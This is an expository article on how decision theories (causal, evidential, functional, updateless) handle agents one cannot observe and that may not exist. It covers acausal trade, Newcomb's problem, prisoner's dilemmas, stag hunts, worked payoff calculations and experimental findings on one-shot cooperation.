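# Reasoning about unseen counterparts: how agents one cannot observe should affect one's choices

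## What is the problem of the unseen counterpart?

An unseen counterpart is an agent that you can neither observe nor communicate with, and that may not exist, but whose choice would matter to your own. The problem of the unseen counterpart is whether the mere possibility of such an agent should change what you do, and by how much. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Philosophers and game theorists have long studied a simpler case, in which the other agent is out of reach but certainly exists. Most discussion of the harder case, in which the agent may not exist, has taken place on internet forums since 2009, and much of that literature consists of posts and comments rather than journal articles.

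One example will serve throughout. You sit in a closed room with one unit of money. You may keep it, or you may pay it to give ten units to whoever is in a second room. The second room may be empty, in which case you lose your unit and nobody gains. If someone is there, they face the same choice towards you. Anything they give you goes into an account whose balance you never see, so you will never find out whether anyone was there or what they did. Kindness towards the stranger would be a good reason to pay, but it is not the one at issue here, so assume that you care only about your own total.

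### Four questions in one

Whether you should pay turns on four things, and each can vary while the others stay fixed.

First, someone must be in the second room. Suppose you put the chance of that at one half. The occupant must also face a matching choice, the counterpart game. If the occupant has no way to pay you, your ten units are a gift and you can get nothing back. Suppose you think four in five occupants would have a way to pay. Then the chance that a counterpart exists and faces the counterpart game is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. This combined chance is the existence probability, *q*.

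Cases also differ in how strongly the two choices are linked. An occupant who decides by tossing a coin will pay half the time whatever you do. An exact duplicate of you, in an identical room and with identical thoughts, will almost certainly do what you do. Dependence, *d*, is the probability that the counterpart cooperates given that you cooperate, minus the probability that it cooperates given that you do not. It is 0 for the coin tosser and close to 1 for the duplicate. If you think the counterpart has a 70% chance of paying given that you pay, and a 40% chance given that you keep your unit, *d* is 0.3. The word "dependence" is loose, since nothing you do affects the second room, and decision theorists disagree about which sorts of connection should count.

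The example's rate of ten units for one is generous. At one for one, two people who each gave up a unit would end up where they started, so there would be nothing to cooperate about. The example also assumes that a unit is worth the same to both people, which is a lot to assume when the other agent may be a stranger with unfamiliar wants.

A high score on one question does not make up for a zero on another. You might be certain that someone in the second room faces the matching choice, and equally certain that this person will decide by tossing a coin. Then your decision to pay is no evidence about what you will receive.

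### Three kinds of counterpart

The person in the second room stands for a counterpart that may exist elsewhere. The room is either occupied or empty, but you don't know which. The problem would be the same if the rooms were separated by a distance too great for any signal to cross instead of a wall.

A counterfactual agent, by contrast, could have existed, but you know that it does not. Suppose the organisers tossed a coin to decide which of two people to put in a room, and you know that you were chosen. The other person might have been there instead, deciding whether to give something up for your sake. *Acausal trade*, a series of forum posts by Armstrong (2017), considers a purer version, in which a trustworthy informant tells you there was an even chance that someone with radically different values would have been born in your place. Armstrong thinks this gives you no reason to serve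 those values, though his answer is disputed. He adds that if modal realism were true, meaning that other possible worlds are as real as this one, and if you cared about what happened in them, the merely possible person would be one more agent living out of your reach.

A counterpart may also be a predictor, an agent that forecasts what you would do and rewards or punishes you for being disposed to do it. A predictor need not face a choice like yours. For example, the second room might hold a judge of character who credits your account with ten units if it judges that you are the sort of person who pays. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would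 take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

In Newcomb's problem you know that the predictor exists, and matters get stranger when you don't. A comment on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a forum post about a predictor that asks people for $100, proposes a rival called No-mega. No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have refused the request, and nothing to anyone it predicts would have agreed. It never asks you anything or gives you a choice, so you could live your whole life without learning whether it existed. No-mega is an opposing counterpart, a possible agent that would reward exactly the choice another possible agent would penalise, and such agents are easy to invent.

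### Working out what to expect

Here is what you end up with in each case, counting from the moment before you decide.

| | Occupant pays | Occupant keeps | Room is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You pay** | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| **You keep** | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If you knew that someone was there, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Two people choose separately, and each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Yet both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Here, each gets nine units if both pay and nothing if both keep. The unseen counterpart adds the last column, where the room may turn out to be empty. Your own total is the same with an empty room as with an occupant who keeps.

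Decision theorists compare acts with uncertain results by their expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is an even chance that the second room holds someone who will pay. Keeping then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5, and paying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1), or 4.

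A prior is your probability before you take a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is your probability afterwards. Suppose your prior that the second room has an occupant is one half. You then hear a hum in the wall, which you would expect four times in five if someone were there and one time in five if not. Your posterior is 0.8. In the plain version of the example there is no hum, so you must rely on the prior alone.

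The calculation above used the same figure, one half, for both acts. The following theories disagree mainly about whether you are entitled to do that.

### Four theories and their verdicts

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the view that you should choose by what your act would cause. Your payment has no effect on what the occupant of the second room sends you, so your chance of receiving ten units is the same whether you pay or keep. Whatever that chance is, keeping has an expected payoff exactly one unit higher, so under CDT you should keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* gives the reason that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will be heads too, but it doesn't make it so. On this view, cooperating with a psychological twin is likewise only evidence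 that the twin will cooperate.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the view that you should choose the act that has the best expected outcome given that you perform it. The probabilities may now differ from act to act. Suppose the occupant certainly exists and thinks much as you do, so that you would put the chance of their paying at 90% if you pay and 10% if you keep. Paying then has an expected utility of 8, and keeping has an expected utility of 1. Under EDT, you should pay if an occupant is likely enough to be there and your choice is strong enough evidence of theirs. A later section gives the exact threshold.

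Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed **functional decision theory (FDT)** in *Functional Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, much as the number on a calculator's display is the output of a sum. Under FDT, you should choose as if you were fixing that output wherever the function is run, whether in your own head, in a duplicate's or in an accurate predictor's model of you. You should therefore pay if it is likely enough that the second room holds someone who decides by the same procedure as you.

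The condition about procedures separates FDT from EDT, even though both can lead you to pay. Suppose an odourless gas that makes people generous has filled either both rooms or neither, and the person in the other room otherwise reasons nothing like you. Your paying is a sign of the gas, and so a sign that the other person is paying too. The standard form of EDT counts this in favour of paying. FDT does not, because the other person's response to the gas is not an output of your decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an older puzzle with the same structure, in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, separately, lung cancer. Abstaining would be a sign that you lack the lesion, but it would not protect you from cancer. They hold that one should smoke in that imaginary world and still take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor, unlike the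 lesion, models your reasoning.

**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** is the view that you should follow the policy that looks best from your prior, even after you learn which case is actual. A policy is a complete rule for what to do on each thing you might observe. Wei Dai sketched the view in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a forum post about an algorithm that chooses its output for every place where it might run, without explicitly updating on evidence. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, gives an example of why the whole rule matters. An agent sees how a coin landed and may take $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of itself, shown the other face, picks differently. An agent that settles each act separately can reason its way to taking the $10, while one that picks a whole policy takes the $20 on either face.

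In the plain two-room case, followers of UDT and EDT do much the same thing. They give up the unit if the other room is likely enough to have an occupant and that occupant is similar enough to them. They reason differently when someone slips a note under the door that reads "the other room is empty". Followers of CDT and EDT decide by their posterior probabilities, so they keep the unit. A follower of UDT asks which rule for responding to notes would have looked best before any note arrived. That rule could include giving up the unit even after this note, but only if what someone would have done for you had the room been occupied depended on what you do when told it is empty.

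### Where the question came from

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Albert W. Tucker named it. Hofstadter (1983) told that history in his May *Scientific American* column, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. In his June column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he reported how twenty of his friends had played a single round without contact. He had hoped to see them use what he called superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike should choose as if they will all choose alike. But each of the twenty knew that there were nineteen others, so none of them had to consider whether a counterpart existed.

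That doubt entered the discussion through online forums. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the opening of LessWrong to February 2009, Nesov's post to March and Wei Dai's to August. The cooperative version became known as acausal trade. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, defines it as two agents reaching a deal although they cannot interact causally. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo, MichaelA and Gertler (2020) call it speculative and add that the agents must be able to predict each other's decisions well enough to act for one another's benefit. This is difficult when you do not know who the other agent is, or whether there is one, because your predictions have to rest on general facts about what sorts of agents are likely to exist.

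Armstrong's 2017 series *Acausal trade* provides the closest thing to a standard model. Its opening post describes *N* rooms, with you in room 1. An agent exists in room *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and tries to maximise its own utility, *u<sub>i</sub>*. Each agent acts only in its own room, where it can lower its own utility to raise that of one or more others. The agents never meet. They are unsure whether the others exist and what they value, and they may not know how many rooms there are. This section uses the two-room case as its example, where you certainly exist but the other agent may not.

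Armstrong simplifies the model in several ways. He takes *N* to be finite, because there is no settled way to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of a world. He skips the negotiation over how to divide the gains and calls a deal fair when both sides benefit equally, each by its own measure. He also rules out trade before existence, so you owe nothing to the goals of an agent you could have been but are not. He warns that dropping this last assumption could change the subject radically, perhaps so much that every agent should serve a single utility function drawn from a prior over all the agents that might have existed.

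## How can a choice bear on an agent one never meets?

Suppose you learn that the person in the second room is an exact copy of you, made by the organisers a minute ago, and that neither of you can tell which is the original. You will almost certainly both make the same choice, gaining nine units each if you pay and nothing if you keep.

Nothing passes between the rooms, so your choice does not cause the copy's. Those who think you should pay say that only two outcomes are left and you should pick the better one. Others say you should keep, because you don't control the copy's choice and so can't pick the outcome. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes the same dilemma between two artificial agents with identical source code, and notes that EDT, FDT and some variants of CDT recommend cooperating. Standard CDT does not recommend it. Treutlein also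 uses the dependency equilibrium, which allows for mutual cooperation because each player's expectations of the other may vary with their own act.

### Lewis's argument

An unseen counterpart is unlikely to be an exact copy of anyone. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that the puzzle arises even without one. He imagines two separated prisoners, each of whom may take a box containing $1,000. If a prisoner leaves the box, the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. If both leave their boxes, each gets $1,000,000, and if both take them, each gets $1,000. If only one takes a box, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

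As one prisoner, you can take a thousand dollars. You may also get a million, but only if the other prisoner leaves their thousand, and nothing you do now affects whether you get it. Newcomb's problem is the same except that you get the million only if a predictor has forecast that you will leave your thousand.

Lewis closes this gap in stages. The forecast does not have to come before your choice, as long as your choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a forecast, either. The million only has to depend on some process that someone could have used to predict your choice. One such process is to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and watch what it does. Replicas can be more or less accurate, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

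EDT and CDT can disagree even when the other prisoner is a very poor replica of you. Suppose you think the other prisoner will match you with probability *a* if you take the thousand, and with probability *b* if you leave it. Taking it is then worth $1,000 plus a million with probability 1 − *a*. Leaving it is worth a million with probability *b*. EDT recommends leaving it if *a* + *b* − 1 is greater than *r*, the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis states the same condition in terms of the average of *a* and *b*, which must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, or 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. The dependence, *d*, equals *a* + *b* − 1, since *b* is the chance that the other prisoner cooperates if you do and 1 − *a* is the chance that they cooperate if you don't. If value is proportional to money, the two theories therefore disagree when *d* is above 0.001. Below that,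 both recommend taking the thousand.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, and Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that any are. One reason for doubt is that a prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, and the more alike you believe the prisoners are, the less likely you must think the two outcomes in which they choose differently. This objection is fair for exact copies but much weaker for Lewis's poor replicas, because someone who thinks the other prisoner is only slightly more likely than chance to choose as they do still takes all four outcomes seriously.

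### Where the link might come from

Your choice is evidence about someone else's if learning what you chose changes the probabilities you assign to what they chose. This doesn't explain why the two choices would be correlated. They might share a cause, or they might result from the same reasoning.

Hofstadter gives two analogies for how choices can match without either influencing the other. Two counties on opposite sides of the United States may vote alike in election after election because their electorates are alike and feel the same pressures. Likewise, a schoolgirl in one county and a schoolboy in the other will both get 39 if they correctly divide 507 by 13. Suppose the girl first writes 49, then checks her working and changes it to 39. She should now expect to find 39 on the boy's paper too, although her correction did not change what he wrote.

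The two kinds of link can produce the same numbers. Suppose the gas that makes people generous is equally likely to have filled both rooms or neither, and that people pay nine times in ten with the gas and one time in ten without it. If you pay, the chance that the other person pays is 0.82. If you keep, it is 0.18, so *d* is 0.64.

Now remove the gas. Suppose instead that you and the occupant use the same method of reasoning, and that before working it through you think it equally likely to favour paying or keeping. Each of you separately departs from its verdict one time in ten, through a slip or a loss of nerve. The chances are again 0.82 and 0.18. Under EDT, paying has an expected utility of 7.2 and keeping has one of 1.8, with the gas or with the shared method. The theories give these verdicts:

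| Who is in the second room | *d* | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of you | close to 1 | keep | pay | pay |
| Someone with your method of reasoning, who sometimes slips | 0.64 | keep | pay | pay |
| A stranger who breathes the gas only if you do | 0.64 | keep | pay | keep |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 0 | keep | keep | keep |

To apply functional decision theory to an unseen counterpart, you need a view about why your choices are correlated with the counterpart's, as well as an estimate of how strongly. That view is hard to form when you are unsure that the counterpart exists.

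### The causal theorist's case

Lewis would take the thousand, for the same reason that CDT recommends keeping in the two rooms. Your choice does not affect what the other person does, and whatever they do, you are one unit better off by keeping. This reasoning does not depend on how alike you are, and Lewis holds that it applies even to people who are certain they will decide alike.

The causal theorist agrees that people who cooperate with their copies end up richer than people who don't, but denies that this is a reason to cooperate. A prisoner who left the thousand and received the million could have had $1,001,000 by taking the thousand as well. A prisoner who took the thousand and got nothing else had no way to get more. On this view, the cooperator did better because of the situation, which neither prisoner controlled.

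One might object that nobody facing an exact copy could have had the $1,001,000, since the copy would have taken its thousand too. The causal theorist replies that to suppose you had chosen differently is to imagine a small change in your own brain and leave the other room as it was. The two of you would then no longer be exact copies, but that is to be expected if one of you had done something else.

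Supporters of FDT reject that way of imagining the alternative. If the same procedure produces both your decision and that of the copy in the other room, supposing that yours came out differently while the copy's did not is like supposing that 507 divided by 13 is 39 in one county and 40 in another. Leslie (1991) similarly argues that if someone in a distant half of the universe really is your double, you can make sure that he throws a stone by throwing one yourself. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He grants that it is not causation but thinks it just as good for getting things done, and complains that Lewis was not persuaded by his own points.

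CDT and FDT disagree about what to hold fixed when you consider an act you may not perform. CDT holds fixed everything that your act cannot physically influence, including the copy's choice. FDT lets the copy's choice vary with yours. I doubt that an example can settle this, because each side can consistently describe every example the other offers. Still, CDT has a clear drawback, since two copies who follow it gain nothing when they could have gained nine units each. Causal theorists can reduce this loss by planning ahead. If you knew that the organisers were about to copy you, CDT would recommend binding yourself to pay, since the copy would inherit the commitment. You cannot do this if the unseen counterpart already exists.

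### What weakens the link

Chance quickly weakens the link between two people's choices. If they share a method that is equally likely to favor either of two options, and each independently departs from its verdict with probability *e*, then *d* is (1 − 2*e*)². It falls from 0.64 when each departs one time in ten to 0.16 at three times in ten, and to zero at one time in two.

A difference in circumstances can do the same. Two people with the same method may get different answers because one has more at stake, or because one sees the offer as a trade and the other as charity. Some doubt that the link holds between agents with different values, which matters a good deal for cooperation across a very large universe.

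The argument is also weaker if you would pay only because you had thought about copies and correlations, since your paying is then evidence mainly about other people who have thought about them. If *d* is 0.64 for the one occupant in ten who has done so and 0 for the other nine, it is 0.064 for an occupant you know nothing about. Hofstadter's definition of superrational players is stricter still, requiring them to be rational, to count on one another to be rational, to count on one another to count on it, and so on without end.

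Similarity between agents can also increase doubt. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems the obvious choice until you wonder whether someone might waver. Then you notice you are wavering yourself, so the others probably are too, which gives you more reason to push. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt and thinks clever players are more prone to it.

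The doubt has to be fairly large before it justifies pushing. If each of the other nineteen independently has a 1% chance of pushing, holding back is still worth about $826 on average. Pushing is better only once that chance passes about 11%.

### What if you already know your own inclination?

Suppose the gas gives people a warm feeling that nothing else produces, and you feel it. You can conclude that the gas is in both rooms and that the other person has a nine in ten chance of paying. Your own choice to pay or keep then gives you no further evidence about them, so *d* drops from 0.64 to 0. Paying has an expected utility of 8 and keeping has 9, so you should keep even under EDT.

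Philosophers say that the feeling screens off the act, meaning that once you take the feeling into account, your act and the other person's are independent. They call this argument the tickle defence, because the feeling could be as slight as a tickle. It began as a defence of EDT in the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. A smoker who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more, so EDT permits it. The same argument is an objection for anyone who hopes to cooperate with unseen agents, because if you know yourself well enough, your act may give you no evidence about what anyone else will do.

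One reply is that people don't know themselves that well. Suppose the warm feeling is an unreliable sign that occurs four times in five with the gas and one time in five without it. If you feel it, your choice is still evidence about whether the gas is there, and *d* is about 0.53, so rough self-knowledge weakens the link only a little.

I think a better reply concerns people who share a method of reasoning. Suppose you notice halfway through deliberating that you are leaning towards keeping. An exact copy of you is leaning the same way, but neither of you has finished, and the copy will reach whatever conclusion you reach. Your inclination doesn't screen off your act from the copy's, because you also share the rest of the reasoning. Only the final verdict could do that, and by the time you know it you have more or less decided.

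That last qualification causes trouble for EDT. Suppose, in the case of the two people who share a method and sometimes slip, that you learn before acting that the verdict is to pay. The other person then has a nine in ten chance of paying, whatever you do, so EDT recommends keeping. Under FDT you should be choosing the verdict itself, so learning it gives you no reason to abandon it. The tickle argument is therefore strong against similarities of mood, desire or upbringing that you can detect in yourself, but weak against a similarity in reasoning that is still going on.

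### Can two agents disagree about whether they are linked?

So far we have assumed that *d* has a correct value that you could in principle find. Some writers on acausal trade doubt this. Suppose Alice and Bob each decide by running a program, and each has read the other's. The programs are too complicated for either to work out in full. Alice notices that the programs have a similar structure, so she thinks they will probably give the same answer.

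Anyone with enough time could check what each program will output. But to work out *d*, Alice also needs to know how likely Bob's program would be to cooperate if hers gave the output it will not in fact give. That supposition contradicts mathematics, so her question is like asking which theorems would be true if 507 divided by 13 were 40. She can't calculate the answer, so she relies on rules of thumb that have worked well for her on questions with checkable answers. Bob does the same with his own rules. They could agree on every checkable question and still disagree about this one, without either having made a mistake.

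Two agents may also have no way of finding out which of their forecasts is right. Suppose Alice considers binding herself to cooperate with any agent that meets a certain condition. She decides against it because she expects Bob to respond badly, but Bob believes he would have responded well. Both lose the benefits of cooperation, and they can't test either forecast because Alice never made the commitment. The same thing could happen every time they deal with each other.

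The disagreement need not be large. Any competent reasoner will expect a near-perfect copy to act as they do, and the methods that work best in mathematics may be much the same everywhere. Agents could also experiment by sometimes choosing at random, though this would occasionally disrupt working cooperation. I think the argument barely affects the case of exact copies. It matters much more when you know almost nothing about how the other agent reasons, because they may not share your confidence in the link.

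### What people do

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and proposed a prisoner's dilemma in which each person made a single choice that applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. *Scientific American* put up the money. Hofstadter asked his friends to try to earn as much money as possible rather than to beat the others, and to telephone their answer the same day with a reason.

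Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators got $15 each. Each player would have received $57 if all twenty had cooperated and $19 if all had defected.

The players' reasons are more informative than the totals. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision but defected on the causal argument that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then treated that number as settled and defected, much as the tickle argument would suggest. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports did not use superrationality either. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, Charles Brenner didn't want a journal to record him as a defector, and Daniel Dennett said he would rather be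 the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it.

The fourteen players who defected may still have been reasoning evidentially. If a player thought that each of the others would match her choice with probability *m*, she would expect to earn 3*m* dollars per opponent by cooperating and 5 − 4*m* by defecting. Cooperating is better only if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A player who had no idea how the group would lean, and who counted her own choice as a first sample of it, would put *m* at two thirds, so under EDT she should defect. Two players drawn at random from the twenty would actually have made the same choice 56% of the time.

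Psychologists have tested what people do once they know the other player's move, which Hofstadter's letter could not. Shafir and Tversky (1992) report in *Thinking through uncertainty* that many people competed when they knew their opponent's move, whether the opponent had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they did not know it. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants played a series of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. In some games they were told that they had been randomly selected for a bonus that let them see the opponent's choice before making their own. *Eristic reasoning*, a later paper on decisions under extreme uncertainty, gives the cooperation rate as 37% when the opponent's move was unknown.

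In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 72 students in China. Each student played 150 rounds in random order, 50 in each of three conditions. They cooperated 19.9% of the time when told the opponent had defected, 30.1% when told the opponent had cooperated, and 35.9% when told nothing. The students believed they were playing anonymous people on a local network, but the opponents did not exist.

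These results seem to violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If you would make the same choice after learning that an event had happened as after learning that it had not, you should also make that choice without knowing. Shafir and Tversky explain the results by arguing that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome although they don't really believe they can. Xin and colleagues fitted a model to the students' choices and response times. They attribute part of the effect to an initial leaning towards generosity, which was weaker when students knew that the opponent had defected.

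A follower of EDT could produce much the same pattern without any confusion. Your choice may be evidence about the other player's move until you know what that move is. After that, it gives you no further evidence, and defecting has the higher payoff. But EDT gives no reason to cooperate more often with a known cooperator than with a known defector, as the students did. Ordinary reciprocity probably accounts for some of that difference. The cooperation rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these motives.

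A clean separation also wouldn't tell us how people ought to choose. In a companion paper on gambles, *The disjunction effect in choice under uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir found that people followed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would prefer after each outcome. A causal theorist can take this as a sign that cooperating with an unknown opponent is a mistake that clearer thinking would correct. But the result of a gamble isn't connected to whether you choose to bet again. A defender of EDT will say that a like-minded opponent's choice is connected to yours, and that the sure-thing principle was never meant for such cases.

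## How likely must the counterpart be before cooperation pays?

Suppose again that you care only about your own total and follow EDT. Paying costs you *c*, and an occupant who pays gives you *b*. Let *s* be the chance that an occupant pays if you keep your unit. The chance that an occupant pays if you pay is then *s* + *d*, by the definition of dependence. You receive *b* only if the counterpart exists, which has probability *q*, and pays.

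Paying therefore has an expected utility of *q*(*s* + *d*)*b* − *c*, and keeping has one of *qsb*. The difference between them is *qdb* − *c*, so you should pay when

*q* × *d* × *b* > *c*.

In the two rooms, *c* is 1 and *b* is 10. If *d* is 0.5, you should pay when 5*q* is greater than 1, or when *q* is greater than 0.2. In the opening example, *q* was 0.4 and *d* was 0.3, so *bqd* was 1.2 and paying was better by 0.2. If *q* had been 0.3, *bqd* would have been 0.9 and you should have kept your money.

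The term *s* has dropped out, so you don't need to know how generous occupants are in general. Someone who thinks occupants pay 90% of the time if she pays and 40% if she doesn't faces the same threshold as someone who puts the figures at 55% and 5%. The first person expects to end up richer, but she has no more reason to pay than the second.

The table gives the value that *q* must exceed when *c* is 1. A *d* of 0.64 corresponds to an occupant who shares your method of reasoning but sometimes slips. A *d* of 0.064 corresponds to a stranger who has a one in ten chance of having thought about such things.

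| Dependence, *d* | Benefit of 10 | Benefit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 0.064 | no *q* is enough | 0.16 |
| 0 | no *q* is enough | no *q* is enough |

Even if the counterpart certainly exists, you have a reason to pay only if *d* is above *c*/*b*, which is 0.1 when the benefit is ten times the cost. A larger benefit lowers this threshold but cannot help when *d* is zero. If the counterpart decides by tossing a coin, for example, *d* is zero. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of paying rises from −1 to 4 and that of keeping rises from 0 to 5, so keeping is always better by 1. The probability that a counterpart exists only scales the reason to cooperate that dependence provides, so even proof of a counterpart gives a self-interested agent no reason to pay without an argument about *d*.

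The same inequality works for other decision theories with a different *d*. Under CDT, *d* includes only physical influence, so it is zero for anyone the agent can't physically affect, and *q* makes no difference to the choice. Under FDT, *d* includes only the link that comes from a shared decision procedure.

### Two assumptions behind the formula

The derivation used the same *q* for both acts, which is wrong if your choice is evidence about whether anyone is there. Suppose the organisers study your character and put someone in the second room 60% of the time if they expect you to pay, but only 40% of the time if they expect you to keep. They always predict correctly, and any occupant decides by tossing a coin. You then have a 30% chance of receiving ten units if you pay and a 20% chance if you keep. That difference is worth one unit, which equals the cost of paying, even though *d* is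 zero. In general, the decision depends on how much more likely you are to receive the benefit if you pay than if you keep. This difference equals *q* × *d* when your choice tells you nothing about whether anyone is there.

Even if you are confident that the other room is occupied, cooperating may not be worthwhile, because the occupant may have good reason to doubt that anyone is in yours. Suppose *d* starts at 0.5 and your *q* is 0.4, but the organisers have told the occupant that there is only a one in ten chance that anyone is in your room. For the occupant the product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.5, so an occupant who follows EDT keeps. If you know all this, you expect the occupant to keep regardless of what you do, and your *d* falls to zero.

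### An absent player in standard game theory

Game theorists use probabilities to handle doubt about who is playing. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, analysed games whose players are unsure about such things as one another's payoffs and available strategies. He gave each player a subjective probability distribution over the possibilities. In the modern version, called a Bayesian game, every player has a type that encodes all of that player's private information (Endriss, 2024, *Bayesian Games*). Players know their own type but have only probabilities for everyone else's.

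We can model an absent player as a type of player that does nothing. The player in the second room is "present" with probability *q* and "absent" with probability 1 − *q*. The present type can pay or keep, while the absent type has only one action, which gives you nothing. The game then always has two players, and you are uncertain about the other player's type rather than whether they exist.

The usual solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player does as well as it can given its beliefs about the others' types and how those types choose. The players choose independently, so if the present type pays with probability *s*, paying is worth 10*qs* − 1 to you and keeping is worth 10*qs*. Keeping is better by one unit for every value of *q* and *s*. The same goes for the occupant, so in the only equilibrium everyone who exists keeps their money, whether *q* is 0.01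 or 1.

Treutlein proves a more general version for games in which each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the players. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of such a game, each type does what is best by its own values in its own part of the universe and can ignore the other players, however many there are.

### When belief is enough

The result depends on one number in the payoff table, the amount you receive when only the other person pays. Suppose that instead of passing your payment to the other room, the organisers give each person ten units only if both pay. That amount then falls from ten units to zero.

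| | Occupant pays | Occupant keeps | Room is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You pay** | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| **You keep** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or rabbits alone. A hunter who tries for the stag without help catches nothing.

Write *S* for the payoff when both cooperate, *R* for the safe payoff, and *L* for the payoff from cooperating alone. Let *m* be the chance that an occupant cooperates. You have a partner with probability *qm*, so cooperating is worth *qmS* + (1 − *qm*)*L*. This is greater than *R* when

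*q* × *m* > (*R* − *L*) / (*S* − *L*).

Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, gives this condition for a hunter whose companion certainly exists. With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 1/10. If *q* is 0.4, you should pay as long as you think an occupant has more than a 25% chance of paying. If *q* is below 0.1, you shouldn't pay even if you are certain that an occupant would.

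This condition does not include dependence, so a follower of CDT can accept it. If *q* is above 0.2, cooperating is worthwhile even with a partner who decides by tossing a coin. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a partner gives you no reason to cooperate at any *q*.

The difficulty then lies in estimating *m*. If *q* is above 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone who exists pays, but everyone keeping is an equilibrium at every *q*. Gold points out that common knowledge of rationality doesn't favour either, because whichever one people expect, each does best by acting as the others expect. Real hunters can talk beforehand or learn from past hunts. You can do neither with someone you cannot observe, so your *m* has to rest on a guess about how people in general would see the game.

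Gold also suggests that many situations usually analysed as prisoner's dilemmas may be stag hunts. That is less likely for agents who can never interact. In the example, the organisers combine the two payments, but no one does this for two agents in distant parts of the universe. Their contributions could combine only in what one of them cares about. Treutlein's model excludes this by assuming that utilities add up. That holds for someone who wants the largest total of well-being everywhere, but not for someone who cares about the average across all inhabited places. If your values do add up, and helping a stranger means giving something up, you face a prisoner's dilemma.

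### Dependency equilibrium

Ordinary equilibrium concepts don't allow cooperation in a single round of that game. They don't allow it over a fixed number of rounds either, if the players are fully rational and have enough common knowledge. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thought the result for repeated play refuted the underlying theory of rationality. He eventually decided to reconsider the single round instead, and proposed an equilibrium concept that allows cooperation there. Spohn (2007) says in *Dependency Equilibria* that he had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted it made sense.

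In the original two-room case, the other occupant is certainly there. The calculation starts with a probability for each combination of choices, rather than a separate probability for each person's choice. If you share a method of reasoning and each of you slips one time in ten, the probabilities are 0.41 for both paying, 0.41 for both keeping, and 0.09 for each of the two mismatches. From these you can work out what each act leads you to expect. As before, paying is worth 7.2 and keeping is worth 1.8.

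The last requirement is that no act with a positive probability is worse than some alternative. These beliefs fail it because they assign an even chance to your keeping, even though they also imply that keeping is much worse than the alternative.

One way to pass is for the two acts to be equally good. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that all the strategies a player might use in a dependency equilibrium have the same conditional expected payoff. In the two rooms, this happens when 10*d* equals 1, so *d* must be exactly 0.1, the threshold from the start of the section. For example, if the occupant pays with probability 0.55 when you pay and 0.45 when you keep, either act is worth 4.5.

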